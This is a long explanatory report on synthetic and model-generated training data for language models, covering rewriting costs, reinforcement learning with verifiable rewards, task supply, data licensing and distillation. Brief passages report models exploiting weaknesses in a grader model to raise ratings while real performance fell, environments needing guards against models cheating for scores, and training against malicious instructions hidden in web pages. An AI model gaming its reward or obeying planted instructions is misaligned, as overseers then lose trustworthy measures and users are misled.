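P and s are also fitted constants. With 5 billion distinct tokens, 60 billion training tokens and no rewrites, the model trains on the text 12 times, and the last factor is 11. If half of the training tokens are rewrites, the model trains on the ordinary text six times, and the factor falls to 5. The penalty is zero when the model trains on each text no more than once.

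### What rewriting costs

The rewriter has Nᵣ parameters. It spends 2Nᵣ operations on reading each token of the source and another 2Nᵣ on writing each token of the new version. If the two versions are equally long, the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD.

Dividing the second term by the first shows that rewriting adds (2/3) × R × Nᵣ/N to the training compute.

| Size of the rewriter | Extra compute if 32% of tokens are rewrites | Extra compute if all are |
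|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the new model's | 2% | 7% |
| Equal to the new model's | 21% | 67% |
| Ten times the new model's | 213% | 667% |

The formula assumes the developer uses the rewrites for only one model, and it leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. By this formula, writing the documents for *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* would have added about 25% to the compute in the smaller experiment and 8% in the larger one. Yang and colleagues did not include this added compute in their comparison.

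Tramel estimates that generating the synthetic part of *Nemotron-CC* took about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. Including the compute used to read the source pages would raise this to about 30%, although the same data can be used to train many models. Tramel roughly estimates the cost at $46 to $87 per billion tokens, or about $90,000 to $165,000 for all 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens.

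*RePro* (2025) reports that rewriting can be worth the compute it takes. In one experiment, training a 1-billion-parameter model four times over on the best 28.8 billion tokens of a web collection took as much compute as rewriting text from the collection and training on the result. The model trained with rewrites scored higher in all five task categories.

### When ordinary text is plentiful

Roberts and colleagues first tested their law with more ordinary text than they could use and with rewrites by SmolLM2, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters. For general text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, where the fitted curve levelled off. Much of the increase occurs because rewriting takes up a smaller share of the total compute as the new model grows. For a model a tenth the size of the rewriter, rewriting 10% of the text adds 67% to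 the training compute.

They fitted the law to budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained four models with 22 billion parameters at 10²² FLOP. The model with 32% rewrites had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the law's prediction. It also predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, although SmolLM2 was trained with about ten times as much compute.

A model can therefore surpass its rewriter, but the new model had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2 and already beat it on six of the sources when trained on ordinary text alone. About a third of the average improvement from rewriting came from one source, a collection of computer code. SmolLM2 had learned from specialised code data that was missing from the new model's ordinary text, so this part of the gain does seem to come from SmolLM2's training data. On mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites reached 100%, which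 Roberts and colleagues also attribute to SmolLM2's better training data in these subjects.

### A rewriter of the model's own size

The second test removed most of that advantage. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion distinct tokens of web text. For each new model, they pretrained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over that text, then taught it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model. These examples totaled 7 million tokens, about 0.14% of the size of the web text, so they could add little outside knowledge. The rewriter then turned the web text into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, and lists of common questions with answers.

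Without rewrites, the 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after about three passes over the text. With rewrites, models at all four sizes tested, from 550 million parameters up, reached a lower loss than the best model of the same size trained on ordinary text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% with enough compute for three passes and 71% with enough for 24. At 71%, rewriting adds 47% to the compute needed for training.

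These budgets include the compute for generating the rewrites but not for pretraining the rewriter, which takes as much compute as one more pass, or a third of the smallest budget and about 4% of the largest. Giving the ordinary-text models this extra compute would hardly change the comparison at the larger budgets, because extra passes were already making those models worse. On a set of question-answering tests, however, ordinary text remained better than rewritten text at budgets of up to six passes.

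This is stronger evidence for self-generated data than experiments with an outside rewriter, and it agrees with Kim and colleagues' earlier result for a 300-million-parameter model. Together with Yang and colleagues' work, it shows that a developer with spare compute can get more out of a fixed collection of text without a stronger model to copy.

### What a rewriter can and cannot supply

Rewriting helps partly because a model that has learned a fact in one form may not produce it when asked in another. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a fact that appears only on web forums. A model may associate it with forum posts and give it a low probability in a conversation with a user. Restating the fact as an answer makes it easier for the model to use in conversation.

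Rewriting also lets a model train on the same fact many times without memorising one wording. Tramel cites an experiment for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in which one pass over ten different rewrites did at least as well as ten passes over a single rewrite. Tramel also cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on facts in several forms such as timelines and memory aids, recalled obscure facts as well as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

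A generated document can also combine information scattered over several pages. The model trained by Yang and colleagues, for example, used personal stories about swollen eyes to write a general guide to treating them. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so training on pairs of related documents may teach connections that a model would otherwise learn slowly.

None of these methods can supply a fact that is absent from both the source text and the generator's training data, such as the outcome of an event after the data ends or the result of an unpublished experiment. When a model goes beyond the source, it may invent something. One page in Yang's collection described the baristas at a San Diego café as average and unable to make good espresso, but a document generated from it described them as amazing. Automatic checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents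 in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

### From experiments to commercial models

The largest run by Roberts and colleagues used 10²² FLOP, about 1/50,000 of the estimated compute for the largest current pretraining runs. By their compute formula, that run trained a 22-billion-parameter model on about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter, while commercial developers often use hundreds per parameter. The test without a strong rewriter used only 5 billion distinct tokens. They also found smaller gains when they started from DCLM, another web collection, which suggests that rewriting may help less when the original pages are already good.

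In their 2026 work on repetition, Qin and colleagues (not the team behind SynthLLM) projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. The 22-billion-parameter result contradicts this, although the new model in that experiment was also learning about code from SmolLM2. Neither study tested self-generated rewrites on a model that large.

According to *BeyondWeb*, the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported substantial use of rewritten text or gains from it. The fullest recent account is the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that the company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the project, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, a trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. Arcee drew its training text from a mixture of 20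 trillion tokens, so if all the generated text went into it, about 40% of the mixture was synthetic. The report does not show how a model of the same size would have performed without the generated text.

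## 2024–2026: reinforcement learning and the supply of checkable tasks

Rewriting human text produces more training data, but few web pages show an expert working through a hard problem step by step. Since 2024, developers have obtained much of this kind of reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer key or a program scores the model's attempts. The model generates its own training data by making these attempts, so tasks that a machine can score become the scarce input.

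### How a score becomes an update

The filtering loops of 2022 and 2023 kept a model's correct answers, threw away the rest and fine-tuned on what was left. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. The method that most open developers now use is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek developed. As Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's "advantage" compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

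advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.732 and each wrong one has −0.577. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

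If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The failures help because a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step. Imagine that an invalid shortcut appears in two of the four right attempts and nine of the 12 wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the right attempts would teach the shortcut. Under GRPO, the advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

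2 × 1.732 − 9 × 0.577 ≈ −1.7,

so the model becomes less likely to use it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this difference in an artificial task where they could check every step. Fine-tuning on successful attempts left many invalid shortcuts in place, while reinforcement learning kept them rare.

Generating 16 attempts at a problem and training on them takes about 21 times as much compute as fine-tuning on one written solution of the same length as each attempt, but it doesn't require anyone to write a solution.

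### A model trained without worked solutions

DeepSeek applied the method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for a correct final answer (or, for code, passing tests) and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Training the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

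Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it used words that signal checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", five to seven times as often.

The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. That is about four cents per attempt, including the cost of training on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

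R1-Zero still depended on existing data to learn to reason. Its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it may have learned indirectly. People had also written most of the questions and the reference answers used to score its responses. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the released model, R1, on thousands of examples that people had helped rewrite and check.

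### New ability, or more reliable use of an old one

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pretraining data still determines what it can learn. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

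Training can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. In a hypothetical example with two problems, training raises a model's success rate on the first from 50% to 95% and lowers its rate on the second from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to about 48%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

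Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it. The researchers also read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard school mathematics problems that it sometimes solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The original models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

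Training for too long on problems the model can already solve may cause much of the decline. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is practically certain to solve it in 256 attempts. Further practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the fifth to twentieth passes over the questions raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

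When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the original model's. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell despite these gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for GRPO, after which the model newly solved 5.4% of problems and no longer solved 6.3%.

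Longer and more varied training has produced more favourable results. Khatri and colleagues report that in ProRL, a 2025 study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned solution strategies beyond its original abilities after 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that these new abilities appeared on tasks where the original model did poorly, particularly puzzles drawn with letters. In its own experiment, training in stages brought a model to a 100% success rate on an invented family of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies.

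Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning both narrowed and widened the range of problems one model could solve, depending on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. When allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model usually solved fewer problems than the original, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the original model rarely succeeded, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

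They then sorted the model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have used these strategies. Cheng and colleagues argue that changes in how often a model chooses each existing strategy are enough to explain both the gains and the losses.

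The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled everything their model had seen. They pretrained a small model from scratch on single steps of a symbol puzzle, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, and the harder puzzles were too long to finish one step at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such puzzles reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", and reused these shortcuts on new puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same behaviour when simplifying logic circuits.

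Studies of models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early on and grew as training continued. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

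Both sides can be right, because they use different standards for what is new. A model that finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts can already solve the problem in some sense, but the solution is of little use until training makes it reliable. It can then become one step in solving a harder problem, as in the symbol puzzle. Reinforcement learning can thus build skills that no text demonstrated, provided that the model learned the component skills in pretraining. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model facts it had never seen, and they used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

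### Returns that rise and then level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta, to measure how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R is the share of correct attempts on unseen questions of the same kind, R₀ is the share before training, and C is compute. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The table shows an invented case in which R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 2.

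| GPU-hours | Correct attempts | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.0% | 4.2 points |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 9.0 points |
| 20,000 | 54.0% | 9.0 points |
| 40,000 | 58.2% | 4.2 points |
| 80,000 | 59.5% | 1.3 points |

In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Cheng and colleagues found such forecasts less dependable, and their accuracy varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

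Training methods differed in both how fast performance improved and how high it could go. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so better pretraining can greatly reduce the reinforcement learning needed later.

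The curve describes training a fixed model on a fixed set of about 52,000 mathematics problems, so extra compute meant more passes over the same problems. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of adding problems to future work, so a developer cannot use their curve to decide whether to buy more chips or more tasks once progress slows.

### Questions wear out

A question is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Easy questions also waste compute, because at a 99% success rate, 85% of groups contain no failure to learn from.

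As the model improves, questions move from too hard to useful to too easy. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of questions that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling by permanently dropping questions once the model solved them in 90% of attempts, and by leaving groups of attempts that all scored the same out of each update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also reports that, for the same number of attempts, questions of medium difficulty gave the best average results. A stronger model therefore needs new, harder questions, which fewer people can write.

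The scoring has to be reliable too. If the answer key is wrong, GRPO rewards the attempts that repeat its mistake and penalises the correct ones. This requirement strongly shapes what a model practises, as DeepSeek's reasoning questions show.

| Subject | Questions | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | match with a known final answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix | tests that run the code |
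| Science | 22,000 | choice of the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | automatic check of the answer |

Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the checks took too long to run. R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on these tasks.

Long tasks give little information for the compute they use. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview published by The Transcript Desk in 2026, Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says it is hard to identify which actions helped when a model works for a long time and gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end.

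### Letting models write the tasks

Models can take over some of the work of making tasks. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and, of the rest, kept those that known incorrect solutions failed. Producing the tests this way took little work because solutions already existed to check them against.

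Writing the questions is harder, and those that Google's PaLM wrote for itself in 2022 were less useful than real ones. *Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in 2025, used no human-written training questions. One model invented small programming puzzles, such as finding an input that makes a given program produce a given output, and tried to solve them. A Python interpreter checked the results. The model received a higher reward for inventing puzzles that it seldom solved, but none for those it never solved, which pushed it towards puzzles of useful difficulty as it improved. Its performance rose in mathematics as well as programming.

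This removes the need for an answer key, because running a program shows what it does, but the model still needs pretraining on human code, and the puzzles are limited to what an interpreter can check. A reward based on difficulty also doesn't measure whether a puzzle teaches anything useful. A model can fail half the time because a calculation is tedious or, where the check is less strict than an interpreter, because the question is ambiguous.

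### Buying tasks and expert time

AI developers now buy much of the training data that models cannot yet generate. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, their spending on outside data rose within two years to billions of dollars a year, while they spend tens of billions on compute. The gap is smaller if data spending includes employees' time and the compute used to generate data, which some people guess is about 20% of all compute.

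Suppliers have grown with this demand. Yao Yi'an (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, that the American company Snorkel AI reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion after its revenue grew 18-fold in a year. Snorkel used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished training data. Its method tries to get more out of experts' time. In a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and used 3,200 hand-labelled records to refine them. The resulting model was 93% accurate at classifying patients by a marker used in cancer treatment.

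Environments for AI agents take more work, because someone has to build the setting, the tasks and the scoring, and make sure a model cannot get a high score by cheating. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how many the industry can make. For example, an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few top experts to hire. McIntyre warned that rushing the work would "just produce slop". Recordings of specialists at work are usually too unstructured for current training methods.

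McIntyre sells environments and benefits if customers believe they are hard to make, but Dubois, whose company buys them, gives a similar account. In the Transcript Desk interview, Dubois said that OpenAI's main constraints in extending reinforcement learning to new fields were collecting the right data and finding people who care about the problem, and that few people have the expertise.

Expert time matters even when compute gets most of the money, as a rough calculation shows. If an expert paid $100 an hour takes five hours to write and test a task, the task costs $500. At R1-Zero's four cents per attempt, that would pay for about 13,000 attempts, far more than are useful for one question. Attempts by larger models working for hours cost much more, so compute can again be the larger expense. The small share of spending that goes to outside data may reflect a shortage of experts to hire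 as well as a greater need for chips.

### Proofs, and work without a cheap check

Mathematics has largely escaped this shortage of reliable scoring. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean a day later. The type of problem DeepSeek had to leave out in 2025 can now provide a dependable reward, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly in Lean.

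Most professional work has no such check. As Dubois explained, a contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a consultant first has to work out what the client wants and find the relevant information. People can disagree about whether the consultant's report is good, and it may take years to learn whether its advice was right. Developers can have another model judge the work, but the gain then depends on whether that model judges the work better than the first model produces it.

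Models can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the model that grades them. When DeepSeek rewarded answers that another model rated as helpful, the ratings kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference ratings only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage.

OpenAI has nevertheless extended reinforcement learning beyond tasks with clear answers. Dubois said that much of the company's recent progress came from adapting methods developed for mathematics and programming contests to everyday work, but declined to say which reinforcement-learning methods OpenAI uses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the models behind the new proofs were trained with a proof checker, how many of their training problems were written by people, or how much compute that training took.

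## 2023–2026: which organisations can compete

Expert-written tasks, human text and computing power all cost money, and different organisations own them. If human data is the scarce input, publishers, data suppliers and companies with many users should gain. If models can generate their own training data, the companies with the most compute should gain. If a strong model's answers are cheap to copy, other developers should stay close to the leaders without owning much data or compute. Contracts, company accounts and test results since 2023 give some evidence for each prediction.

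### What owners of text can charge

AI developers have begun to pay for some text. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the forum Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, and the Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's five-year deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp at more than $250 million. Sellers are also licensing different uses separately. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look up passages in some of its books but does not license those books for training.

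The price of books depends heavily on how a developer gets them. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but had infringed copyright by downloading about 7 million pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement became final in July 2026, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article on AI companies' bulk purchases of old books. The settlement covered about half a million works, or roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic had also spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books, which it scanned and destroyed. Licences may be very cheap. TMTPost cites a publishing executive who put current offers to authors at about $10 a book for permanent training rights.

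If a book has 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens is 10 million books.

| Way of obtaining text | Price | Cost of a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement | about $3,000 a book | $30 billion |
| Permanent licence | about $10 a book | $100 million |
| Rewriting web pages, by Tramel's estimate | $46 to $87 per billion tokens | $46,000 to $87,000 |

The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so it is not the going rate for new books. But even the $10 licence costs over a thousand times as much per token as rewriting, so developers have a strong reason to get more training data from the text they already have. The book database ISBNdb, which now buys books for AI companies, lists more than 111 million titles. Licensing them all at $10 each would cost at least $1.1 billion for some 11 trillion tokens. Few developers could pay that.

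The labour that went into training text is worth far more than the text's owners can charge for it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. Even at low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

A rough calculation for Meta's Llama 3-70B gives a similar result. Its 15 trillion training tokens are about 12 trillion words. At 40 words a minute, typing them would take 5 billion hours and cost $5 billion even at $1 an hour. Renting the chips for the training run would cost about $10 million, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak speed.

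Owners of existing text can charge only a small part of this because a developer who finds one archive too expensive can usually train on something else. Experts who write new material to order are in a stronger bargaining position. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data for the later stages of training costs more than the additional compute those stages need. As evidence, it cites Scale AI's revenue, which was about $870 million in 2024 and which the company expected to more than double in 2025. The comparison covers only that additional compute, and developers' total spending on compute is much larger.

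Suppliers of expert data and environments have clearly gained from the shortage. But they sell to any developer that can pay, so their success does little to help developers without the money to buy from them.

### Data from a developer's own users

A company's records of how people use its models are harder to buy. When a programmer rejects a suggested change, or a customer complains that a spreadsheet is wrong, the company learns which requests its model handles badly. It can turn those requests into training tasks and sometimes use the person's reaction as the score.

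In 2025, for example, the software company Cursor used reinforcement learning to train the model that suggests edits in its code editor, with a reward that depended on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, see much less of this information because many customers run the models on their own computers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Their advantage would also grow over time, since a better model attracts more users, who provide more feedback.

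Its size is still unclear. The leading companies have not published a comparison of models trained with and without such records, and people sometimes accept wrong answers. Suggested code edits are an easy case because the programmer reacts within seconds.

### What it costs to lead

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the accounts of OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare how much compute goes into developing a model besides the training run itself. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

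| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These figures measure spending, and chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations. Even so, the price of one successful run greatly understates what it costs to reach the frontier. DeepSeek's figure of $202,000 for training R1-Zero, for example, excludes the pretrained model and the experiments behind it.

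Spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its data on chip users. Much of that compute serves customers. If about 20% of it goes to generating data, a guess that nobody outside the company can check, OpenAI would spend about $10 billion on making data in 2026, over six times Anthropic's settlement with authors.

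By comparison, the News Corp deal costs OpenAI about $50 million a year, or 1% of what it spent on research compute in 2024. Spending is therefore more consistent with the prediction that self-generated data favours companies with compute than with the prediction that data owners gain most. However, a developer doesn't need to own chips if it has money or investors and is allowed to rent them. MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research, and Anthropic and Google rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX.

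### Imitating ChatGPT

Followers can train on data generated by another company's model, which is cheaper than generating data with their own. In March 2023 a team at Stanford released Alpaca, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In blind comparisons, members of the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

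Later that year, for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

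The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the mistakes in them. More imitation data barely improved test results, but a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that organisations trying to catch up should work on better pretrained models. Scale AI later tested a LIMA-trained model and found the same weakness in preference ratings.

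### Copying reasoning from DeepSeek-R1

Two years later, distillation copied much more than style. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions in which R1 had reached the right answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the Qwen versions' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

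| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1's solutions. After more than 10,000 updates, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, which was trained on those solutions. An organisation that could train on a stronger model's solutions could therefore skip most of the trial and error and still get a better result.

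Distillation takes far less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 4,500 times as much. Alibaba had already paid for that pretraining and released the model for free.

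Several things had changed since Gudibande's experiment. R1's examples showed the full reasoning, DeepSeek had checked many of the answers, and the Qwen models had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining. Mathematics is also the subject most favourable to distillation. The distilled Qwen 32B was 3 points behind R1 on MATH but 9 behind on GPQA, which requires more knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses that, across a wider range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, but not by ten times. The evidence is indirect. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. Many followers face a tenfold gap in compute, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute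 in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

### The allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a company trying to catch up can do it as an ordinary customer unless the model's owner objects. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a congressional committee, according to Defense One (2026).

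Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced the exchanges through payment methods, internet addresses and other technical records. Most of the requests concerned programming, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

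According to Anthropic, the companies wanted more than answers from Claude. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude the verifier for reinforcement learning. Distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks. Grading and tasks are the scarcest inputs to reinforcement learning, and both are harder to recognise in the finished model than copied text.

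The volumes suggest that copying mattered much more to some companies than to others. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. That much data could improve a few skills or train a grader, but it is unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek's progress.

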